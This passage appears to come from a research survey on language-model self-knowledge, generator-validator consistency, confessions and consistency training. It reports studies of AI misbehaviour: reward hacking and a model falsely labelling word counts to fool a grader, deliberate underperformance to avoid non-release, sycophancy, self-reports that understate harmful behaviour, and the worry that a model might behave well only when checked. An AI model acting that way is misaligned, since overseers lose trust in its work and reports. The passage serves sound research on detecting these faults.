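A model can describe itself accurately without self-knowledge. If it predicts that it would refuse to explain how to build a bomb, it is probably right, but anyone who has read a little about AI assistants could make the same prediction. To show that a model has knowledge specific to itself, a tester has to compare its predictions with those of an outsider that has the same evidence.

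In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's statements about its own behavior with that behavior. They asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete a phrase such as "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They asked about a property of the response because a model could produce the response itself by ignoring the hypothetical and completing the phrase. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

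Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 such questions with correct answers about its own behavior. They trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model, then tested both on datasets held out of training. The table shows how often two of the models predicted correctly.

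| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it was much worse than Llama at predicting Llama. GPT-4o was better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o, so Llama was not simply better at this kind of task. More examples would probably not have helped GPT-4o match Llama at predicting Llama, because in a separate analysis its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at around 35%.

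After teaching GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, Binder and colleagues also changed that behavior by training the model on 1,000 ordinary responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behavior. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behavior. They suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then reads off the property it was asked to predict.

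That would also explain why the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character. A long text may be too much to simulate before answering.

One of the negative results shows why a model's predictions about itself should be compared with another model's predictions about it. Llama learned to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers, and it was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same records, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy, so Llama's accuracy doesn't show self-knowledge by itself.

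### How similar the outsider is

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways besides which of them is the target, including their training data. Llama may predict Llama better because its predictions and its answers come from the same tendencies. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for this by including outside models that are almost copies of the target.

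They used 21 open models, some of which differ only in the random numbers that their training started from. In the grammar experiment, each model saw pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. Song and colleagues measured a model's preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ in two ways. The direct preference is the difference in the log probabilities that the model gives them:

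log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The researchers measured a model's stated preference by asking it about the sentences, for example which is better English, and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies. They then calculated how well model A's stated preferences correlate with model B's direct preferences, for every A and B, including A = B.

The correlation was higher when A and B were the same model than when they were unrelated, but no higher than when they were near-copies. If models could consult their own probabilities, it should have been distinctly higher when A and B were the same model. After the researchers adjusted for how similar two models' direct preferences were, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. Even within one model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. The chance-corrected agreement between the two methods was also only about 0.25, though both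 usually picked the grammatical sentence. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same result.

However, Song and colleagues asked the models which sentence was better English, not which one they would be more likely to produce. A linguist could answer that question from a grammar book without considering which sentence she would be more likely to say. The larger models were more accurate when asked than when judged by their probabilities, so they may have been drawing on better information. The experiment shows that a model's judgments can be good without reflecting what it would produce, which is another form of the generator-validator gap. It is weaker evidence that models can't predict their own behavior when asked to. Song and colleagues also note that larger, closed models might do better.

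The two studies are compatible if a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from the fact that no other model is as similar to it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes roughly this view. It accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to their access to the concepts they have learned, but concludes that these experiments don't demonstrate a mechanism by which a model is aware of its own processing. The mechanism may not matter much to someone who only wants reliable predictions, but it matters more if those predictions have to cover situations in which even very similar models behave differently.

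### Results from 2026

Researchers have since tested newer models, with mixed results. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) compared models including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash on four tasks, without training them to predict themselves. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word of its own response. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

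Some of these tasks may not require self-knowledge. In one, a model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess it. Every model scored above 90%, but two copies could succeed because they associate the same words. In another, the model has to predict, without reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. But Naphade and colleagues conjecture that asking for a prediction leads the model to analyze the dilemma more broadly, which could explain the result without self-knowledge. They also didn't adjust for how similar the models were.

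*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its behavior helped other models predict what it would do. They helped more than explanations written by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning a model wrote before answering, which the models from other families didn't see. However, the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out such reasoning, also had an advantage.

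The broadest study, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), is much less favorable. It tested nine models using nine existing tests of behaviors such as caving in to a user, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policy. It ran three of the models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without reasoning. Each test covers a range of situations. In the test for caving in, each situation is an exam subject, and the test measures how often the model abandons a right answer in that subject when the user objects.

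Each model predicted its rate in every situation, and the predicted rates were then correlated with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behavior. The test was repeated with questions about "capable AI agents in general", and with other outsiders.

| Source of the prediction | What it was based on | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
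| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, averaged | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | Measurements only | 0.53 |

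Seeing the test questions helped, but asking the model about itself instead of about AI agents in general did not. The figure of 0.35 slightly overstates how well the outsiders predicted, because an average of several predictions contains less noise than a single one. A fairer comparison tests whether a model's predictions fit its own behavior better than they fit the behavior of other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, so the predictions contained little that was specific to that model.

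Self-reports could do poorly if the models all behaved alike, because each model would then have little to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to one model. The share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, because the same subjects are hard for every model. It was as high as 97% on tests of whether an agent follows a policy, but self-reports did poorly there too. The results of those tests are also hard to forecast, since even the better-informed predictor saw only how each interaction began. The large models did not give significantly better self-reports than the small ones, though the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

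The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave more favorable estimates. Given the same description, they put their own rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general, and their own exam accuracy higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation, but they had predicted beforehand that self-reports would understate harmful behavior.

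Differences between the tasks may explain much of the conflict with the earlier studies. Binder and colleagues asked a model about its response to a single prompt, and a model can work out that response, or something close to it, while answering the question. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model does something across many prompts, and they suggest that no single run of the model contains this information. Similarly, people can tell what they are about to say more easily than how often they interrupt others.

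Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied questions about what caused a particular response in *Would this change your answer?*. In 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that generates random numbers, giving the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. Researchers can then ask the model whether this renaming would change its response, and check its answer against the two sets of 30 responses.

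Karvonen and colleagues generated thousands of such cases and trained models on them. The models became much better at predicting the effect of changes in new cases, including ones from a different source of prompts. The researchers do not attribute the improvement to introspection. Anyone who knows that programmers use "max" for an upper limit could guess that the name misled the model.

### Judging whether a reply followed the rules

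In other studies, a model judges whether an existing reply did what the model's developer or user wanted. Several companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, compared these rules with the models' replies and with the models' own verdicts on those replies. They call agreement among all three "three-way consistency", which extends the two-way comparison between generator and validator.

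The study took 46 rules from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google. It used GPT-4.1 to write prompts that test each rule, keeping 20 per rule. One of OpenAI's rules asks the model to be "rationally optimistic", and one prompt testing it was written as a message from a student who had failed an exam. GPT-4.1 broke the rule by making unrealistic guarantees in its reply. A model from the same company then judged whether each reply complied with the rule.

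By this measure, Anthropic's model complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. The models can't be ranked fairly on these figures, because each company had its own rules and prompts. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, so its newer model may never have been meant to follow them. The researchers also chose prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad replies, so the rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

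A rule's wording can also cause a conflict between rule and verdict. One OpenAI rule tells the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and to disclaim expertise. Judges marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues regard this as a fault in the rule and in the judges' literal reading of it. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looks for such faults in the text of the rules. It also points out that outsiders don't know which version of its rules a company used to train a given model, so the model may be following one the company has since replaced.

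Three-way consistency does not protect against endorsement bias. However, Ahmed and colleagues had models from all three companies judge the replies, and the average scores were close to those from the company's own model. This makes it less likely that the models were lenient toward their own company's replies. It also means that the verdicts required no special self-knowledge, because a model from another company could reach a similar conclusion from the rule and the reply.

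### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model reports on whether it followed instructions. After the model answers, it is asked in a further message for a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. Unlike a validator in a fresh conversation, the model can still see the original request and everything it wrote in reply.

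OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess violations in its answers. A judge rewards the confession separately, based only on how honest it seems, and admitting a violation never lowers the reward for the main answer. In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", apparently to convince the grader, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

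On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so readers also need the rate of violations to work out how often the model failed to confess to one. It would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions half of the time, but 44% if it broke them a tenth of the time.

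In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues explain why they expect this training to produce honest confessions even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose that on a difficult programming task, a model has a 10% chance of finding a real solution and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Trying to trick the grader earns more reward on average. But if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge, an honest one will earn more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time, which should be easy to achieve when the model can point to the trick it used.

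OpenAI tested this idea on tasks that required counting words, using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every violation.

The argument is strongest when a violation is easy to point out. If an answer contains a subtle flaw, the model can claim that nothing is wrong, and the judge has to check the whole answer again after already missing the flaw once. OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as not noticing a mistake. A model can't confess to a mistake it doesn't detect, just as a validator can't reject a mistake it doesn't detect.

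Barak and colleagues found that training generally made the model more likely to admit a violation, but its confessions seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model is told that a score above 50% will prevent its release, which gives it a reason to answer badly. The model often admitted to giving wrong answers without admitting why. This omission is serious because a deliberate wrong answer calls for a different response than a mistake.

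Barak and colleagues also made a first comparison between confessions and a model's written reasoning. They gave one or both to a monitor, a separate model used to detect properties of the first model's behavior, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Confessions may do better on other tests, because many of the tests in this comparison measured the influence of a hint or bias rather than wrongdoing.

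This comparison doesn't show whether a model has an advantage in reporting on itself. A confessing model can draw on the internal activity from when it wrote its answer, including reasoning it never put into words. As of their January 2026 post, Barak and colleagues still hoped to test whether this access makes a model more accurate about its own conversations than about another model's. If it doesn't, a second model could write the same report after reading the conversation. The report would still be useful for finding violations, but it wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge.

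### What a small gap says about self-reports

A model with a small generator-validator gap will probably approve most of what it writes on the kinds of task tested. This doesn't show that the model is good at predicting its own behavior, because to do that it has to anticipate text that doesn't exist yet rather than judge text it has been given.

A model can judge its own output well and still describe its behavior inaccurately. Llama 3.3 misjudged only 9.5% of its own examples and non-examples in the 2025 study by Mancoridis and colleagues. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked it how often it would abandon a right answer under pressure, its answer was 0% for every exam subject, though its measured rates varied by subject. Conversely, a model could reject a third of its own slant rhymes and correctly report that it does so.

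A small gap is more relevant to reports on finished work, because a model must recognize flaws in a text both to confess them and to validate the text. But a small gap can still be misleading, because a model that overlooks the same mistakes when it writes and when it judges will also leave them out of its confessions. Whether it would admit the flaws it does recognize depends instead on its honesty.

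A user who wants to know what a model would do in a situation should run it in that situation if possible. When that isn't possible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model's behavior, or showing the model the situation and asking what capable AI agents in general would do. In their tests, answers about AI agents in general were at least as accurate as the model's answers about itself, and less flattering.

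## Training models to agree with themselves

If a model contradicts itself, a developer can train it further until its answers and judgments agree. This is called consistency training, and it is attractive because it requires few or no known correct answers. The model produces both the answers and the judgments, and a program checks whether they match. But they can come to match either because the model corrects its mistakes or because it makes the same mistake in both.

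### Keeping the pairs that agree

The earliest of these methods for generators and validators comes from Li and colleagues, who called it consistency fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a small set of examples.) It has four steps:

1. The generator answers a set of unlabeled requests, and the validator judges the answers.
2. A program discards every pair in which the answer and the verdict conflict.
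3. The researchers train the original model to reproduce the remaining answers and verdicts.
4. The trained model repeats the first two steps, which yields more agreeing pairs, and the researchers train the original model again on the larger set.

If x_G and y_G are the generator's prompt and answer, and x_V and y_V the validator's prompt and verdict, the training maximizes the average over the remaining pairs of

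log p(y_G | x_G) + log p(y_V | x_V).

On some tasks, half of the requests are for wrong answers, so the remaining pairs can include verdicts of "no" as well as "yes".

The next table shows how this training affected Alpaca-30B, averaged over the six tasks described earlier. Agreement before training is higher than the 59.9% given there, mainly because this time the model wrote out its reasoning on the two arithmetic tasks.

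| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 65.1% | 85.9% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| Generator's score | 63.9% | 76.4% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| Validator's accuracy | 79.9% | 87.2% | 88.3% | 88.4% |

As a control, Li and colleagues trained the model on all the pairs, including the conflicting ones, and agreement stayed at 63.4%, so the improvement came from the filter rather than the additional training. Training on the filtered pairs also raised agreement by 15 to 21 percentage points on writing styles, trivia questions and harmful questions of kinds that the training had not covered.

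In the third round, agreement rose slightly while the generator's accuracy fell. Most of the drop came from plan arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.5% while agreement stayed at 97%. If accuracy and agreement were measured on the same kind of answer, the validator was approving many wrong answers, even though it classified 96% of a separate labeled set correctly.

### When agreement is a good filter

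Li and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy to filtering. An answer that both modes support is more likely to be right than one they disagree about, so the model trains on better answers than it usually gives. This works only if the validator accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. On a topic where the validator reproduces a common misconception, it might accept 30% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. If the generator is right half of the time, only 25% of the training answers would be right, and they would train the generator to repeat the validator's mistake. Average accuracy could still rise if the validator does well on other topics.

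When one mode is much better than the other, the agreeing pairs mostly reflect the better one, and only the weaker one has much room to improve. On trivia, the validator's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 69.6%, but the generator ended at 67.5%, slightly below the control's 68.4%. On prompt prioritization, both scores rose, the generator's from 41.8% to 83.7% and the validator's from 81.7% to 99.6%.

If a model is weak at both generating and validating, agreement between the two may be a poor measure of quality. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on harmful questions with a smaller model, Alpaca-7B. Agreement rose from 58% to 71%, but the validator was less accurate than the control, at 85.1% against 89.9%.

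### Which mode should teach the other

Consistency fine-tuning changes both modes at once. *RankAlign*, the 2025 method of Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, takes one mode as the teacher, and in its main version the teacher is the generator. The researchers start with questions paired with candidate answers, and compute the probability that the generator gives each answer. They then sample two pairs whose probabilities differ by at least a set margin. Call the more probable pair w and the less probable one l. The training minimizes

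−log σ(β[log P(yes | w) − log P(yes | l)]),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and β controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The loss is small when the validator is more inclined to say "yes" to w than to l. It doesn't depend on whether either answer is right.

Across three small models and four tasks, this training raised the correlation between generator and validator scores by an average of 31.8 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect. For Gemma-2-2B on hypernymy (naming the category something belongs to), the correlation rose from 76.4 to 94.2, and accuracy changed little.

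On trivia, the same model's correlation rose from 19.4 to 56.8, but both modes got worse. The share of right answers that ranked among the generator's 100 most probable first tokens fell from 88.6% to 44.5%, and the share that the validator accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%. The two modes share weights, so training the validator can also change the generator, and the loss doesn't prevent this because it rewards only the order of the validator's scores. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as mild, which is fair for the Llama models, whose generators hardly changed on trivia, but not for this model.

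They also tried training the generator to follow the validator, which closed less of the gap. They suggest that the generator's probabilities may be better calibrated than the validator's, because producing text is closer to what the model learned in its original training. But this version sometimes improved the generator more. On hypernymy, the generator's accuracy at separating right from wrong categories rose from 83.7% to 90.2%, though the correlation reached only 87.1. A developer who wants better answers might reasonably prefer this version to the one with the higher correlation.

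### FLORA

In July 2026, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues introduced FLORA, which also trains the generator to follow the validator and adds the correction for how common an answer is. They chose tasks on which the validator was better than the generator.

The training data are pairs of candidate answers to the same question, some with labels. Let y⁺ be the answer that the validator scores higher and y⁻ the other one. The loss is

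−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)) + λ_G N_G + λ_V N_V.

Here s is the corrected generator score described earlier. FLORA-Neg corrects the score with the negative prompt, and FLORA-PMI uses the unconditional correction. N_G is the ordinary training loss on answers labeled right, N_V is the loss on the correct verdicts for labeled answers, and the two λs weight these terms.

The researchers also use the labels to catch the validator's mistakes. If a label shows that y⁺ is wrong or y⁻ is right, they drop the pair so the generator doesn't learn from it. The generator can still learn the validator's errors from unlabeled pairs.

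The table shows correlations after training on HumanEval (programming), IFEval (following instructions) and hyponymy (naming members of a category).

| Training | HumanEval, Gemma-4-31b | HumanEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | IFEval, Gemma-2-9b | Hyponymy, Gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 30.4 | 35.5 | 48.0 |
| Labeled examples only | 28.5 | 56.3 | 29.5 | 64.0 |
| Consistency fine-tuning | 49.0 | 53.5 | 0.8 | 50.8 |
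| RankAlign | 40.9 | 69.5 | 29.9 | 75.2 |
| FLORA-PMI | 66.8 | 58.9 | 62.8 | 73.8 |
| FLORA-Neg | 76.3 | 68.5 | 34.4 | 72.2 |

FLORA's largest advantages are on IFEval and on HumanEval with the Gemma model, where it reached 76.3 against 49.0 for consistency fine-tuning. But RankAlign had a slightly higher correlation than FLORA on hyponymy and on HumanEval with Qwen. In that last case, training on labeled examples alone also separated right programs from wrong ones better than FLORA, with an AUROC of 94.1% against 88.9%.

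The wrong correction can make performance worse. On IFEval, FLORA-Neg lowered the Gemma model's AUROC from 78.2% to 60.8%, while FLORA-PMI raised it to 85.1%. The correction also matters more for some tasks than others. Leaving it out of training lowered the correlation by 16 points on HumanEval but by less than two on each of the other tasks.

There are two reasons to be careful with the HumanEval result. First, the researchers appear to have scored every method there with the unconditional correction, which gives the untrained Gemma model a correlation of 22.4. The same model scores 38.5 with the negative prompt, so the starting point was better than the table shows. Second, all the correct programs have capitalized variable names, so a model could learn from the labels to favor capitals both when it generates and when it judges. That would raise the correlation and the AUROC without improving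 the model's understanding of code.

All of these measures use fixed lists of candidate answers, many of them written by other models. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show an effect on the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. So it remains unknown whether a user would get better programs from the trained model.

### Coherence as a source of supervision

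A model can become more accurate by training on its own output, even though this adds no new facts. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the information comes from the model's original training, and that a single answer uses only a little of it. Their theory covers several methods for improving a model without feedback, such as debate between copies of the model.

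They consider a complete set of answers, one to each question, and define its coherence as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model:

log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

A set is coherent if each answer is easy to predict from the others. Suppose a model gives "Mount Kenya" a probability of 55% as the highest mountain in Africa and "Kilimanjaro" 45%. On its own, the first answer wins. Now add three related questions, such as which of the two mountains is higher. If the model has accepted Kilimanjaro, it gives each of the three matching answers a probability of 90%, because many facts it has learned fit together. If it has accepted Mount Kenya, it gives each matching answer only 60%. The joint probabilities are

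0.45 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.33 and 0.55 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.12.

The set with Kilimanjaro is more coherent, so choosing it corrects the mistake without anyone supplying the right answer. A validator's verdict can serve the same purpose as a related question.

Comparing every possible set of answers would take far too long, so Qiu and colleagues propose starting with any set, then repeatedly picking one question and drawing a new answer to it based on the current answers to all the others. Under mild conditions, this leads mostly to highly coherent sets.

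Qiu and colleagues argue mathematically that coherence guards against overfitting, in which a model matches its few labeled examples but does badly on new ones. A standard remedy is to penalize complicated hypotheses, meaning those that were improbable before seeing the examples. Maximizing coherence minimizes this penalty when the model supplies the probabilities. They prove that, among penalties of this kind, the best guarantee on accuracy comes from the probabilities closest to those of the process that produced the right answers. For language models, they argue, the pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process.

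This also explains the failures. If a misconception is common in the training text, the false answers may support one another better than the true ones do, and training for coherence will then favor them. Conspiracy theories, for instance, are often coherent. The proof shows that coherence is the best penalty in its class for a given approximation, but not that the approximation is good. It also assumes that the order in which the model reads the answers doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of real models.

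### The case for consistency as a general goal

Pres and colleagues want developers to make consistency a standard part of training. They argue mainly that ordinary training misses some faults because it scores each reply separately. For example, one user asks, "MSG is harmful for you, right?" and a model agrees that it's best not to eat too much. Another asks, "MSG is safe and just adds flavor, right?" and the model agrees again. Each reply might seem acceptable on its own, and only comparing them reveals the sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

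Their proposal is to add a term to the usual training objective L:

L + λ × (the expected value of φ).

As before, φ is 0 if the replies are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and the weight λ sets how much φ counts. Changing φ lets the same procedure address sycophancy, sensitivity to wording, contradictory facts or inaccurate self-reports. Pres and colleagues argue that saying how two replies should relate is often easier than saying what a good reply is. They hope that a model trained on some of these relations will also satisfy others, just as models learn to follow instructions in general from a limited set of examples.

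They also raise several objections to their own proposal, including the overly cautious answers mentioned earlier. If a model told both users that opinions on MSG vary, φ would be 0, but neither user would have learned anything. To address this, they suggest also training for helpfulness or limiting how far the model drifts from its earlier behavior. They accept that consistency could also make a model rigid on tasks where the right reply depends on context, and they leave open how serious this problem would be.

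Another worry is that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere may lead a model to form a general picture of itself, including how people test and train it, because that is an efficient way to stay consistent. A model with bad aims could use that picture to behave well only when someone was checking. Pres and colleagues reply that a model that reliably describes its own behavior should be easier to oversee, and that deception is harder to keep up across many related questions. But their reply depends on the training making the model's descriptions accurate, and a consistent cover story would also satisfy many versions of φ.

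### What happens when a model is already misaligned

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether consistency training makes bad behavior better or worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways:

- Reward hacking: the model games the way its work is graded, for example by writing a program that only handles the known test cases.
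- Emergent misalignment: training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, leads to harmful behavior more broadly.
- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which is 6.
- Spurious correlation: the model relies on an irrelevant cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions ambiance.

They used seven models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They ran the training five times on each of the five smaller models and once on each of the two largest, which produced 108 misbehaving models. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the bad behavior again.

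Five of the methods have the model write new training examples. With self-confidence, it writes three replies and keeps the one it assigns the highest probability. With diverse decoding, a separate small model picks among replies sampled in different ways. Multi-view consistency keeps a reply only if it matches the model's reply in another format. In self-refinement, the model improves its own draft, and in self-rewarding, it writes a score from 0 to 5 before its reply. The other two pair a neutral prompt with a version that encourages misbehavior. Bias-augmented training (BCT) trains the model to give the same reply to both, and activation training (ACT) trains it to have similar internal activity for both.

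The table shows how often bad behavior decreased across all seven methods, and the average change in its rate for BCT and ACT. If the methods had no effect, about half of the runs would show a decrease.

| Behavior | Runs in which it decreased | Change with BCT (points) | Change with ACT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
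| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Among the other five methods, diverse decoding and self-refinement most often reduced reward hacking, in 74% of runs. Self-refinement and multi-view consistency most often reduced emergent misalignment, in 78% and 76% of runs. No method reliably reduced sycophancy. Self-confidence was the worst of the five, reducing it in 15% of runs, and diverse decoding came closest to an even split, reducing it in 42%.

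Africa and Mani argue that consistency training weakens behavior that varies and strengthens behavior that is stable. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while their reward-hacking models used many tricks. In support, they report that the replies of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times more on reward hacking than on sycophancy. This is only indirect evidence of stability, because it compares two models rather than one model under different prompts.

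In control experiments, training models on single self-written replies, without any scoring or selection, still reduced reward hacking by about 7 points on average and hardly changed sycophancy. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on ordinary replies rather than from agreement. Selection and refinement seem to have increased sycophancy, since self-confidence raised it by 4.2 points and self-refinement by 7.8. But choosing replies with an outside reward model, which involves no self-agreement, also increased it. A preference for agreeable replies could explain both results.

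The results also depended on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the Llama base models, but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. In the largest models, the training eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking. Each condition was run only once, so this could be due to chance.

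An earlier study by Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the replies that the models learned to copy. A well-behaved model usually answers a neutral prompt properly, so training it to answer the tempting prompt the same way spreads good behavior, but their models were already sycophantic. This is plausible, but the neutral prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no opinion to agree with, so it isn't obvious what a sycophantic reply would look like.

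The training also affected behavior it wasn't aimed at. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, and the average went from 0.003 to 0.113. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to deal with sycophancy before consistency training and to rerun safety tests afterward. They studied deliberately misaligned models and used other language models to judge much of the behavior, so the size of these effects in commercial models is unknown. None of the seven methods filters answers by a yes/no verdict as Li and colleagues did, and the study didn't test models that deceive strategically.

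### When inconsistency is justified

Consistency training assumes that contradictions are faults. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) takes this view of moral questions. It converts replies to moral scenarios from GPT, Mistral and Llama models into logical statements, finds conflicts even within a single school of ethics, and concludes that the models' moral judgments are unstable.

Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*. Their co-authors include Itamar Pres, who is also the first author of the case for consistency training. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency is sometimes justified under each. They would treat consistency as a norm that a model may depart from when it has a recognizable moral or contextual reason and makes that reason clear.

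A classic case in ethics is a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. A model might hold that lying is wrong and still advise lying to the murderer. A φ that required the same verdict on every lie would train the model to abandon a defensible answer. Adding exceptions to the principle could make the two verdicts consistent, but someone would have to list the exceptions before writing φ, and moral philosophers haven't agreed on a list.

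The argument is much weaker for a sum or a slant rhyme, where the context gives no reason to change the verdict. It matters for consistency training because Pres and colleagues propose one procedure for all of these cases. A developer would have to decide which differences between replies are mistakes for each kind of question.

### A test that the model has trained on

Training on a consistency test also changes what the test can show. For example, the faulty sine program from the beginning returns about 0.208 for 12 and −0.154 for π − 12, which should be equal. Suppose a programmer makes it return the average of the two, 0.027, for both inputs. The program now passes the test, but the right value is −0.5365, so it is still wrong and the test can no longer detect the error.

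The same can happen with a generator and a validator. Suppose the generator produces 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. Before training, the validator accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Of the 780 accepted answers, 150 are wrong, or 19%, compared with 30% of all answers. Now suppose training raises the acceptance rates to 98% and 90% without improving the answers. The validator accepts 956 answers, of which 270 are wrong, or 28%. Agreement has risen from 78% to almost 96%, but the validator's acceptance is now almost no evidence that an answer is right.

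Real training may also improve the answers, as the first rounds of consistency fine-tuning did, but we can't tell from the agreement rate whether it has. In the third round of that fine-tuning, the agreement rate rose while the generator got worse. RankAlign's correlation on trivia also rose while both modes lost accuracy. Even in models not trained for consistency, a high agreement rate was weak evidence of reliability, because the more consistent models in the medical study were no safer.

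Testing a model with new prompts and tasks can show whether it has become more consistent in general. For Gemma-2-2B on hypernymy, RankAlign raised the correlation by 17.8 points with the prompts used in training, and by 14.0, 11.9 and 23.0 points with three other sets of prompts, so the model had learned more than the wording. The effect was less reliable across tasks, and training the same model on trivia lowered its correlation on hypernymy by 20.3 points. A model that repeats its mistakes in every wording would still pass these tests, so to find out whether the answers have improved, a developer has to compare a sample of them with evidence that wasn't used in training.
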